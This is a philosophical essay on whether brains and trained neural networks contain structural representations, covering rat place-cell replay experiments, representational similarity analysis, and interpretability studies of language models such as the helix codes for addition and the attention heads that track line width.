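The preference for causal descriptions fits Egan's claim that causal facts provide the explanation. But these scientists were also hesitant to add the gloss. One reason may be that the examples were mostly ordinary detectors. The descriptions mentioned no component that compares one state with another, and no bad consequences for anyone when the face area responded to a house. Someone who thinks content requires these features should hesitate too. The results are therefore better evidence of how researchers describe detectors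 than of how they would describe the rat's map. In any case, neither agreement nor uncertainty among scientists could settle whether content is real.

In their 2026 reply, *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa accept that "representation" is ambiguous but deny that this makes it defective. They think a scientific concept depends partly on the kind of knowledge researchers want from it, which here is an explanation of how nervous systems perceive, remember and decide. Nobody yet knows whether that explanation will involve single neurons, networks or changes over time, or which features of the environment it will mention, so a precise definition would have to rest on guesses. They still reject some uses of the word, such as using it only for professional advantage.

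This is a reasonable defence of tolerance while research continues, but it would be stronger with a criterion for having found the answer. A general lack of knowledge about the brain also doesn't explain why a single scenario should leave researchers unsure, when they could have said that the scenario lacked the necessary evidence.

Their main example is the retina, whose neurons respond to pressure as well as light, which is why we see flashes when we press on our eyes. Scientists say that these neurons represent light and not pressure, because only the response to light is connected with vision. Egan can point out that scientists reached this conclusion by asking about vision. A realist can answer that, long before anyone asked about vision, animals found food and avoided predators because their retinas responded to light.

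## Evidence from brains

Philosophers who defend structural representations cite the rat's hippocampal map more than any other example from the brain. Researchers have recorded from the map's cells and interfered with them, so we can ask how much evidence supports calling it a structural representation. For the map to qualify, relations among the cells have to match relations among places, something in the rat has to respond to the relations among the cells, and the rat has to do worse when the match fails. Recordings can establish the match, but the other two conditions are hard to test without an intervention.

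### Place cells and the relation between them

Each place cell fires mainly when the rat is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. A researcher who records from enough of these cells can work out where the rat is, but the same is true of any good set of detectors.

The cells form something more like a map because those with neighbouring fields tend to activate one another. Suppose three cells have fields at 10, 20 and 80 cm along a track. Activity in the 10 cm cell will spread readily to the 20 cm cell, but much less readily to the 80 cm cell. The map therefore depends on co-activation and not on the cells' positions in the tissue, where adjacent cells may have fields at opposite ends of a room. If we moved the cells without changing their connections, the rat should find its way as well as before. If we left them in place but strongly connected the 10 cm cell to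 the 80 cm cell, we would add a shortcut to the map that doesn't exist on the track.

Ordinary place cell activity is well suited to tracking where a rat is. But as *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* (2022) points out, a rat that wants to reach a distant goal needs to represent somewhere else and work out a path to it. Researchers have looked for this in sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of fast, rhythmic activity that occur when a rat sleeps or pauses. During ripples, place cells often fire in the order of a path the rat has taken. The review *Is there a pilot in the brain?* reports that such a replay lasts about 50 to 100 milliseconds, far less time than the run itself.

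Replay could help a rat choose a route in the following way:

1. While the rat explores, cells with neighbouring fields fire close together in time, which strengthens the connections between them.
2. When the rat pauses, activity starts in the cells for its present location and spreads along the strong connections to cells for places further away.
3. One sequence follows one route, and another sequence follows an alternative.
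4. Another part of the brain responds to a difference between the sequences, such as which of them reaches the cells for the food sooner, and the rat sets off along that route.

*Hippocampal sharp-wave ripples in waking and sleeping states* (Roumis and Frank, 2015) suggests that replayed paths could help an animal evaluate possible routes. A computational model in *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* shows that the brain wouldn't need to store each route. In the model, a memory of the goal steers neural activity, while the connections between neurons keep it moving through adjacent places. The resulting sequences include new paths across familiar ground and help the simulated animal find its goal.

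The last step introduces relation-sensitivity. The component that responds to the sequences could be simpler than the one in the list. For example, it could send the rat towards the place right after its current one in a single sequence. It would then respond to the order of the cells without comparing the lengths of two routes.

### Sequences before a run

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded hippocampal place cells in rats in an open arena with 36 food wells. The rats alternated between searching for food at an unpredictable well and returning to a home well that reliably had some. Before a rat set off for a remembered goal, its place cells fired in brief sequences that tended to lead from its location to that goal. The sequences also predicted the path the rat was about to take, even when it had not made that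 journey before.

This is strong evidence of a mapping that the brain can activate offline, since the cells fired in an order that matched a path through the arena before the rat had moved. The new journeys are especially informative because the rat couldn't have been replaying a single stored run. But a sequence can predict a choice without causing it, since another part of the brain might have picked the goal and then influenced both the hippocampus and the rat's legs.

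Learning also seems to change the sequences without adding detectors for the goal. In the 2022 study of ripples, the goal quickly began to appear in ripple activity, but place fields did not accumulate there. If the rats had only acquired a better goal detector, we might have expected more cells to fire at the goal.

In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, rats saw food arrive in a part of their environment they had not yet visited. While the rats rested, their place cells fired in sequences that corresponded to that part, but not to a similar part without food. The study's reviewers were cautious about calling this planning because forward and reverse sequences were equally common. If the rats were planning a route to the food, one might expect more sequences to run towards it than away from it.

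Gillespie and colleagues gave a more direct reason for caution in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice* (2021). Their rats had to remember which arm of a maze currently had the reward, and the task encouraged replay just before each choice. The replayed places did not predict the rat's next choice. The rats more often replayed places where they had found rewards earlier and places they had not visited recently.

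These results don't rule out that rats use replay to compare routes. Someone considering two ways home will think about the one they reject, so we shouldn't expect every replayed path to match the choice. But a rat choosing where to go next has little reason to concentrate on places it has neglected. That pattern makes more sense if replay keeps old memories from fading. The mapping would then be just as real, but the rat would use it to maintain its knowledge of the maze rather than to choose its next turn.

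### Interfering with the map

In *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012) interrupted ripples in rats learning to alternate between the outer arms of a W-shaped track. From the centre, a rat had to choose the outer arm it had not visited last. From either outer arm, it only had to return to the centre. Ten of the 14 rats received electrical stimulation through implants. In six of these, the stimulation interrupted ripples as they began, while the other four served as controls. Jadhav and colleagues found that interrupting ripples made the rats worse at choosing the correct outer arm throughout training, but not at returning to the centre.

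The interruptions left the place fields intact, as the intervention test requires. But the stimulation cut the sequences short instead of making them match the track less well. So the experiment shows that the rats needed something that happens during ripples, but not that they needed the order of the cells to match the order of the places. A sharper test would be to make the cells replay a false shortcut and see whether the rat tried to take it.

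It is also unclear what the rats needed the ripples for. To choose the correct outer arm, a rat has to remember where it has just been, so the interruptions may have affected its memory rather than its ability to compare routes. *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory* (2009) found that eliminating ripples after training also made rats perform worse. Those rats had already made their choices, so the interference presumably affected how well they stored what they had learned.

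Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024), in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, used three tasks in which rats had to learn new locations in every trial or every daily session. Disrupting ripples while the rats were awake did not affect their performance. If rats generally relied on ripples to plan their next run, these rats should have done worse. This result may be compatible with the earlier one if awake ripples contribute to learning gradually, over many days. Disruption would then impair rats learning the rule for a W-shaped track, but not rats that already knew their task's rule and only had to remember the current locations.

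In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (2020), Robinson and colleagues used light to activate small groups of place cells in mice running through a virtual environment. When they activated cells whose fields were at the reward location, the mice tended to lick as though they had arrived there. This is good evidence that place cells influence behaviour and that their influence depends on which places they correspond to. But it concerns the individual cells, not the relations between them, so it is similar to making a frog snap by stimulating its bug detector.

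We know that place cells fire in orders that match paths, but the evidence that the brain uses this order is much weaker. There is some evidence that rats do worse without ripples, but little direct evidence that another part of the brain responds to the order of a sequence, or that distorting this order would send a rat the wrong way.

### Maps that may only save wiring

In the primary visual cortex (V1), the map is visible in the tissue, where an image spreads across the cells in a stretched form. The brain's map of the body, known as the sensory homunculus, has a similar layout, with cells for the fingers next to cells for the hand. Gualtiero Piccinini considers such layouts structural representations. Facchin disagrees in *Neural Representations Unobserved* (2024), arguing that a neuron affects behaviour through its connections and its responses to signals, and that its position in the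 tissue affects neither.

Facchin supports this argument with experiments on the brain's maps for touch and movement. Konstantin Hartmann and colleagues connected infrared sensors facing in all directions to the part of rats' brains that contains the body map. In some rats, the connections matched the map's layout, so that the front sensor stimulated the area for the head. In others, the front sensor stimulated an area for the side or rear. All the rats eventually became good at telling infrared lights apart, although those with matching connections learned faster. Facchin concludes that the layout doesn't guide what the rats do.

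The result is less decisive than it looks, because learning can change how the rest of the brain uses the signals. If an experimenter scrambled a rat's place cells and gave the rat weeks to adapt, it might also learn to navigate again, but that wouldn't show that its original map had been useless. Hartmann's experiment also changed which sensors sent signals to the cells, as Facchin acknowledges, so it didn't test the effect of layout alone.

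He also cites research on how the motor cortex develops in young animals. As they gain better control of their movements, more sites in the map come to control more than one limb. If the map represented the body with one site for each part, it would become less accurate as the animals became more skilful. A defender could answer that the motor cortex represents actions, many of which involve several limbs. This is plausible, but the map would then no longer resemble the body in the way that made the homunculus an appealing example.

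These layouts may simply keep connections short, though Facchin notes that some researchers have found only a weak relation between layout and connection length. They could also be a side effect of how the brain develops. Neither explanation requires the brain to respond to the distances between cells. So although we can see the map in V1, we have little reason to think the animal uses its layout. The hippocampal map consists of connections that affect how the cells behave, even though it isn't visible in the tissue.

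### Can we find the vehicles?

Facchin's larger argument is that nobody has observed a structural representation in the brain at all. Many philosophers think neuroscience explains our abilities by describing physical mechanisms, and that structural representations are parts of those mechanisms. If so, we should be able to find them as we find other parts. Facchin takes Gładziejewski's four conditions and asks whether anything in the brain meets them. He requires a single vehicle whose parts correspond one to one with the parts of its target. He considers three main candidates:

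- A single neuron's response has no obvious parts that could stand for parts of the target. When a cell in V1 fires at a tilted bar, nobody thinks that the first spike represents the left end of the bar and the last spike the right end.
- A neural map has parts, but they don't correspond one to one with things in the world. Place cells also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events. Facchin compares this to a map on which one dot stands for both Paris and Rome.
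- An activation space contains all the patterns of activity that a region can have. Similar patterns may go with similar things, but the region can have only one pattern at a time. Facchin argues that patterns that never exist together can't be parts of one vehicle.

The objection to neural maps is most serious for the hippocampus. Suppose one cell responds to both the north corner of a room and the smell of cocoa, and it activates a cell for the east corner. The activation might represent that the two corners are close together or that the smell is close to the east corner. Weakening the one-to-one requirement to a homomorphism doesn't help, at least on Shea's definition, because a homomorphism is still a function and can't pair one vehicle with two things.

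However, the cells work together. If a second cell responds to the north corner and to a rough floor, activity in both cells indicates the north corner, though activity in either one alone does not. A defender can therefore treat patterns across many cells as the vehicles. The task can also narrow down the correspondence. If the first cell's connection to the east corner helps the rat find its way and its response to cocoa does not, Shea's account favours the relation between the two corners.

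If the patterns in a replay are the vehicles, Facchin's objection to activation spaces applies again, because the patterns occur one after another. Shea defines a structural representation as a collection of vehicles, which need not exist at the same time. Facchin replies that a collection of possible states is an abstract object and can't be part of a mechanism. But the patterns in a particular replay are physical events, and a process can consist of events that happen at different times, as a melody does. The connections that produce the replay do all exist at once, but Facchin doubts that they can be the vehicles either, because each connection may help store many different contents.

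Facchin's survey concentrates on how neurons respond to outside stimuli and largely sets aside activity that the brain produces by itself. He explains that we lack a way to tell which of this activity represents anything, or what it represents. But researchers do have a way to connect one kind of it, replay, with places. They record where each cell fires while a rat is running, then use that record to work out which places the firing sequences during rest correspond to. This doesn't prove that the sequences are representations, but it means that his argument largely doesn't apply to replay, which is the best candidate for offline use.

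Facchin later distinguished structural maps from structural simulations, spaces and dynamics, and said that his argument about the brain applies only to maps, so defenders could switch to simulations. Matej Kohar, another critic, accepts that one kind of simulation is compatible with explanation by mechanisms. His examples are motor emulators, models of the body that the brain could use to control movement.

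A replay that steps through the places on a route looks more like a simulation than like a map on paper. Facchin warns that if defenders treat structural representations as simulations, they can no longer say that thinking consists of computations on those representations, because a simulation is a process and not something that a process operates on. That loss seems minor in the rat's case. The important questions are whether the order of the steps matches the route and whether the rat uses that match, and we can investigate both without deciding whether to call the whole sequence one vehicle.

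### Representational similarity analysis

Researchers often study activation spaces with representational similarity analysis, which compares patterns of activity with one another. Suppose a scanner measures four small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels, while a person looks at pictures. The numbers here are invented:

| Picture | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
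| Cat | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Hammer | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Saw | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

A common measure of the distance between two patterns is 1 minus their correlation. Each pattern here has an average of 5. The dog pattern differs from this average by 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the cat pattern by 3, −1, 1 and −3. Multiplying these differences voxel by voxel and adding the results gives 9 − 1 − 1 + 9 = 16. The squared differences add up to 20 for each pattern, so the correlation is 16/20 = 0.8 and the distance is 0.2. The same calculation for every pair gives a table of distances:

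| | Dog | Cat | Hammer | Saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Cat | 0.2 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Hammer | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Saw | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the table of brain distances, the dog and the cat are close together, and so are the hammer and the saw. Researchers then compare the whole table with another, which might come from a monkey's brain, a computer model or people's judgments of how different the pictures are. Suppose people judge the dog and the cat to be as alike as the hammer and the saw, and rank the other four pairs in the same order as the brain distances. The two tables would then match, although the second contains no measurements of the brain.

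This makes the method a good way to look for structural correspondences. *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation* found that while people were planning, routes to the same goal produced more similar patterns than routes to different goals. The routes overlapped equally in both cases, so shared locations can't explain the difference. This suggests that the relations we find among patterns depend partly on the person's goal.

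But we can't tell from the distances whether the brain compares the patterns. A circuit that treats a picture as an animal whenever voxel 1 is above 6 would classify all four pictures correctly while responding to one pattern at a time. The distances would be the same whether or not another circuit measured how far apart the dog and cat patterns are. They would also be the same if we swapped the readings of voxels 1 and 4 in every row, so we can't use them to work out where in the tissue the activity occurred.

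Two patterns can also be similar because of what the brain does with the pictures. Facchin gives the example of a smiling face and a puppy, which might produce similar activity because people like both. Experimenters can try to separate such reactions from the representation of the pictures, but they can't do so from the table alone.

Facchin also objects that the table of distances isn't in anyone's brain. This is true but not very damaging, because the table records real relations between patterns that are in the brain, just as a table of distances between towns records real distances without being part of the landscape. It matters more whether those relations have any effect.

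### What does structure add?

Even if the brain uses relations among its states, it might not need them. Mann (2025), in *Quantifying information in structural representations*, raises this problem by measuring the information that relations carry. Suppose eight people have different heights, and the sign AB means that A is taller than B. If all 8 × 7 = 56 possible signs are equally likely, each carries log₂ 56, or about 5.8 bits. Knowing which two letters a sign contains identifies one of 28 pairs, which provides about 4.8 bits, and the order of the letters provides the remaining bit.

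The relation between the letters therefore carries information about the relation between the people. But if we replaced the 56 signs with arbitrary symbols that have no parts, each symbol would still carry 5.8 bits, so the amount of information can't explain why a brain would use structured signs.

Structure seems to make some tasks easier. When we add a town to a map, we can immediately measure its distance from every other town. A list of the distances between 50 towns has 1,225 entries, and adding another town means adding 50 more. Mann finds this intuitive but warns that nobody has yet supported it with a formal theory. Computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory a problem requires grow with its size, generally treats a problem as equally hard in any reasonable format. Saving one resource also tends to require more of another. For example, a machine could compare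 two numbers quickly by comparing two masses, but it would have to be enormous to distinguish very large numbers that are close together.

Mann suggests comparing particular algorithms instead, including the energy they would use in a brain. For example, a rat in an environment with 50 places could store the best first move from each place to every other, which would require 50 × 49 = 2,450 entries. If something blocked a passage, many of these entries might be wrong, whereas a map would need to change only the connections that cross the passage. But looking up an entry could be faster than searching a map. Which method is better depends on how often passages become blocked and how much a delay harms the rat.

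Artiga and Martínez (2025), in *Editors' introduction*, present another article from the same journal issue as an attempt to meet Mann's challenge. In that article, Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, propose what they call the Correspondence Network Framework. It starts from the idea of a classification, which sorts individual things, called tokens, into types. Suppose classification A sorts a rat's visits to a maze into "left arm" and "right arm", and classification B sorts bursts of firing into "pattern 1" and "pattern 2". One function, f^, pairs "left arm" with pattern 1 and "right arm" with pattern 2. Another, fˇ, pairs each burst with the visit during which it occurred. The two classifications match perfectly if, for every burst b and every type of visit a,

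fˇ(b) is of type a ↔ b is of type f^(a).

A visit was to the left arm if and only if the burst during it had pattern 1. Mamak and Miłkowski call a partial match an infocorrespondence. It requires the condition to hold for only some tokens and some types, so 18 correct bursts out of 20 would be more than enough.

This requirement is so weak that an ordinary detector can meet it. The framework relies on how the system uses several correspondences together. For example, one group of cells might track the rat's location from landmarks while another tracks it from the rat's own movements. If the two groups indicate different locations, the rat has evidence of an error. Mamak and Miłkowski require that a system be able to check its vehicles against one another in this way, but not that it be able to use them while cut off from their targets. They suspect that the frog's bug detector doesn't represent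 anything, because frogs don't seem to register that they have swallowed a dummy instead of a bug.

The framework can also account for cells that respond to several things, which Facchin raises as a worry. The same activity can belong to more than one classification, and different parts of the brain can use it differently. A pattern in the visual cortex might carry information about shape for one process and about motion for another. This describes the brain better than a one-to-one mapping between cells and the things they represent. Mamak and Miłkowski use the same point against Kohar, who argues that the structure of the vehicles can explain success without mentioning similarity. They reply that similarity also depends on the target, so the vehicle's structure alone can't determine it.

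But the framework explains how a system could detect its mistakes more fully than it explains how a system could use relations among its states to deal with relations in the world. A system can check two sources against each other without exploiting a structural correspondence. For example, different readings from two thermometers in one room can reveal an error, but the difference between the readings doesn't stand for a difference between two temperatures.

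Mamak and Miłkowski think it also explains the results of representational similarity analysis. In human and macaque brains, activity patterns for living things tend to form one cluster and those for inanimate things another, with smaller clusters for categories such as faces. An arbitrary code wouldn't produce these clusters. The addresses in a computer's memory, for example, don't become more alike when their contents do. Mamak and Miłkowski conclude that similarity is a principle by which the brain organises information.

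A simpler explanation, though, is that dogs and cats both have eyes and fur, so cells that detect eyes and fur will fire for both. The patterns will then be similar whether or not anything compares them. Mamak and Miłkowski accept that the analysis alone can't identify a representation, and advise researchers to look for later processes that use the patterns and detect errors in them.

That is sensible advice, but it doesn't provide the comparison Mann asked for. An orderly code may be useful because small errors do little harm, as with the ordinary thermometer but not the scrambled one. Mann says complexity theory is poorly equipped to measure this tolerance of errors. To show that the tolerance explains why brains use structure, somebody would have to work out how much error, time or energy an orderly code saves in a real circuit.

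## Finding structural representations in trained models

Trained neural networks are much easier to experiment on than rats' brains. Researchers can record every unit, change one state while leaving the others alone, and rerun the network as often as they like. They can therefore test a network more directly for structural correspondence, relation-sensitivity and success dependence. Whether a language model's states concern the world or only text is a separate question.

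### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called activations. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, the list has 4,096 numbers, so it defines a point in a 4,096-dimensional activation space. A direction in this space is a way of changing many activations together in fixed proportions, as walking north-east changes latitude and longitude together.

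Researchers train probes to read a property off these activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

p = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b.

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations, and training adjusts the weights and the constant b until p is close to the right value on a set of examples. If the probe then works on new examples, the property varies along some direction in the activation space.

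Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark provided an influential early example in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They used linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2 and Pythia models. Williams describes the result for time as an ordering: when a prompt mentioned an event, the activity along a certain dimension fell between its values for earlier and later events.

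A probe's success on new examples is good evidence of a mapping. Newman objected that some relation will always fit if we can choose it freely, but the probe wasn't free to choose a relation to suit the new examples. However, the probe isn't part of the model. Researchers trained it to respond to a direction, and the model might have no component that does the same. Similarly, a scientist might be able to read the order of places from the colours of a rat's brain cells even if nothing in the rat's brain responded to those colours.

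A successful linear probe can also mislead us about the shape of a representation. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that tracks how many characters are on the current line of text. A linear probe accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count, yet the model's states for different counts lay along a twisting curve, not a straight line. Similarly, we can tell how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase from their height alone, even though the stairs also turn. A component of the model might rely on the curve's twists as well as on the direction the probe found.

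### Turning countries into capitals

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change its activations and see what happens. Williams discusses an experiment of this kind by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick, *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2024). Their prompt named the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the model added a particular vector to its activations, without which it would have answered "Poland" instead of "Warsaw".

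The experimenters then added the same vector to the model's activations for other prompts. A state that would have produced "China" now produced "Beijing", and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". Often the right capital only moved up the model's ranking of possible answers, and in 37% of cases the vector had no effect. The vector failed less often on other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense.

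One vector can work with many countries only if the difference between a country's state and its capital's state is roughly the same each time. Suppose the states have only two dimensions, with Poland at (2, 1), Warsaw at (2, 4), China at (5, 2) and Beijing at (5, 5). Adding (0, 3) to either country's state then gives the state of its capital. The relation between the states matches the relation between a country and its capital, and the model would give wrong answers without this match.

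But this process doesn't require comparing one state with another. The model adds (0, 3) to whatever state it is in, so it is no more relation-sensitive than the bee that associates yellow with sugar. Williams suggests a mechanism that would respond to the relation itself, in which the model might calculate the step from France to Paris, both of which are in the prompt, and apply it to Poland. He calls this extension speculative. The 37% of cases without an effect suggest that adding one vector is at most part of how the model finds capitals.

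### Adding numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more detailed account of how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. They propose that each model's state for a number a is a combination of nine quantities. One is a itself, and the others are

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

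For each value of T, the numbers lie around a circle and return to the same position every T steps. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position on the circle for T = 10 because they have the same last digit. With one circle and the straight line for a, the numbers would form an ordinary helix, like the thread of a screw. Kantamneni and Tegmark also call the version with four circles a helix.

They divide addition in GPT-J into four steps:

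1. The model forms a helix code for each number at that number's own token.
2. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both codes to the last token of the problem.
3. In layers 14 to 18, blocks of units called multilayer perceptrons use these codes to build the helix code for the sum.
4. Later blocks and a few attention heads turn that code into an answer.

The process is like turning a clock hand. On the circle for T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees. To add 27 and 64, we start at 7 × 36 = 252 degrees and turn a further 4 × 36 = 144 degrees, which brings us to 396 degrees. This is the same position as 36 degrees, so the sum ends in 1. The other circles and the line help determine the rest of the answer, 91.

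Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the codes by giving GPT-J a problem and replacing its state for the first number with the fitted helix code for a different number. In the layer where this worked best, the replacement raised the score of the answer to the problem with the new number by 7.21 on average. Copying in the model's whole state for the new number raised the score by 8.34, and a polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the result isn't merely due to the curve being flexible enough to fit anything. On some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activations, which suggests that the models' number codes have further structure.

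The third step is the least understood. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses an identity such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

but they couldn't isolate this calculation in the model.

If they are right about the rest, the model uses a well-ordered set of codes but doesn't compare them. Like Shea's circuit that adds two neurons' firing rates, it should give the same result for 27 + 64 as for 30 + 61, even though the first two numbers are further apart. The arrangement of the codes still matters, because turning by a fixed angle adds a fixed amount only if equal steps between numbers correspond to equal angles. That arrangement lets one mechanism handle every sum, as with the honeybees' dances. So the helix helps explain the model's success, but it isn't a structural representation in the sense that requires relation-sensitivity.

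### What an attention head compares

Attention heads are better candidates for such a component. A head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and it copies more from tokens with a higher score:

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y).

Here x stands for the activations at the current token and y for those at an earlier one. W_Q and W_K are weight matrices learned in training, and the dot stands for the dot product. The head therefore responds to the relation between the two sets of activations.

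Mallory argues that transformers have several kinds of representation at once. Some content belongs to directions in activation space, and some belongs to the distances between activations that attention heads make available to the rest of the model. A third kind is purely nominal. For example, some systems label tokens with arbitrary numbers, and the relations between those numbers mean nothing. A language model's representations may therefore have no single format.

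This is a good argument that transformers contain machinery for reading relations, but it doesn't show that every attention score represents one. If W_Q x were the same at every token, the score would depend only on the earlier token, and the head would work as an ordinary detector. We have to look at what a particular head responds to and what the model does with the result.

### Comparing positions in a line of text

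Gurnee and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. When a text has lines of limited width, the model has to predict where each line will end, although it receives only a sequence of tokens and can't see the page. In one prompt, the lines have at most 50 characters and the current line already has 42. The word "tin" would fit but "aluminum" would not, so the model should start a new line before "aluminum".

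The model tracks the number of characters on the current line with ten features, each most active over a certain range. For example, one is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, since each responds to part of the line. Together the features trace the twisting curve, most of which fits into six dimensions of the activation space. The model also has a curve for the width of earlier lines, which it stores at the tokens that end those lines.

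Certain attention heads compare the two. A simplified version shows how. Suppose the state for a count of i characters is an arrow of length 1 at an angle of 2i degrees, and the state for a line width of k characters is an arrow at 2k degrees. A head turns the first arrow forward by 10 degrees and then takes the dot product, which for arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them:

score = cos(2k − 2i − 10).

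| Line width (k) | Characters so far (i) | Characters left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.87 |
| 80 | 75 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 45 | 35 | 0.50 |

The score is highest when there are five characters left, however wide the line is. Raising both the width and the count by 30 leaves the score unchanged, but raising only the width changes it. The head therefore responds to the difference between the two quantities, a difference that the addition mechanism ignores. Curved codes are useful because they make this peak possible. If the model represented each quantity by the length of an arrow in a fixed direction, the dot product would multiply the two lengths and would not peak near the end of the line.

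Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in the weights of a real head. Before the head transforms them, the directions for a count and for the same line width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the direction for each count is almost perfectly aligned with the direction for a slightly greater width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern. A single head's output can be similar with 5 characters left and with 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets, and their outputs together distinguish all the relevant distances.

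The model then has to compare the space left with the length of the next word, which isn't in the text yet. It represents these two lengths along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

This is the clearest case so far of a system using a relation between its states. A component compares two vehicles, and the difference it responds to matches a difference between two lengths. Researchers can inspect the weights that make this comparison, which they can't do in the rat's brain.

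The model's success also depends on these states. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activity for 42 characters with the average activity for other counts, they could change whether the model started a new line. Removing the dimensions that carry the count made the model much worse at predicting line endings but hardly affected its other predictions. But these experiments changed or removed individual vehicles, not just the relations among them, so they do not satisfy the intervention test.

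### Does a closer match improve performance?

A study from November 2026 comes closer to that test. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes four months after June. Earlier research had found that the model treats June as 6 and adds 4, using circles like those in the helix. The original model answered 36.3% of the questions correctly. It was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but did much worse with larger sums.

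Ordinary training on the correct answers raised the model's accuracy to 71.9%. Todd and colleagues then trained another copy without feedback on its answers, only pushing its states for the months and the numbers towards evenly spaced positions on the ideal circles. This copy reached 73.3%.

The improvement is weaker evidence than it looks that a closer match causes greater success, because training the circles evidently changed other things too, and those changes produced most of the improvement. When Todd and colleagues inserted the improved positions on the circles into the original model and left its other activations alone, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Inserting the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most recovered most of the improvement.

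There is a similar result for line breaks in the same model, where the states for character counts lie roughly on a helix. R² measures how closely the states fit an ideal helix, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Version of the model | Fit to the ideal helix (R²) | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained on line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Trained only on the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |

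The version with the best helix doesn't make the smallest errors, and inserting an improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. Removing the three main directions of the count greatly increased the error, while removing three random directions had no effect. The model therefore depends on these states, but making their arrangement more regular does little by itself to reduce the error. The original arrangement may already have been good enough for the components that use it, or those components may rely on aspects of the activations that the ideal circles and helix leave out. In either case, how well a structure fits a researcher's ideal is a poor measure of how much the model uses it.

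### Any network can match any algorithm

Researchers often state their explanations as algorithms and then search a network for states that correspond to the algorithm's variables. According to the theory of causal abstraction, the network implements the algorithm if the two respond in the same way to corresponding interventions. One usually tests this by swapping states:

1. Run the network on one input, called the base, and on another, called the source.
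2. Use an alignment map to translate the activations of each run into a new set of coordinates, some of which stand for a variable of the algorithm.
3. Replace those coordinates in the base run with their values from the source run.
4. Translate back into activations, let the network finish, and check whether it gives the output that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

This is a stricter test than probing because the states have to affect what the network does. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that any network can be mapped onto any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the alignment map can be. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always produce different activations, that for each output, every layer has some state that would produce it, that the algorithm's steps can be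 fitted to the order of the network's layers, and that the network already gives the right answers.

The theorem holds because of its assumptions about activations. If each input produces distinct activations, a complex enough map can recover the base and source inputs from them, compute the algorithm's answer, and output activations that produce that answer. The map then does the computing, like the table of instructions that made a scrambled thermometer work with a heater.

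Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. Their task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with the right name. They started with untrained language models, whose weights were random and which couldn't do the task. They then trained maps that aligned these models with an algorithm for doing it. The swaps gave the algorithm's answer every time.

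Even without such powerful maps, many explanations can fit one network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest removed. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations as a combination of logic gates. They also mapped two algorithms onto the network's states and tested the mappings by intervening on those states. They found 159 mappings that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

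One algorithm for XOR might check that at least one input is true and that not both are. Another might check whether only the first is true and whether only the second is, then return true if either check succeeds. Méloux and colleagues count such explanations as incompatible because they attribute different intermediate steps to the network. They also count the same algorithm located in two different parts of the network as two incompatible explanations. They found more explanations in larger networks and fewer in networks trained on several tasks at once.

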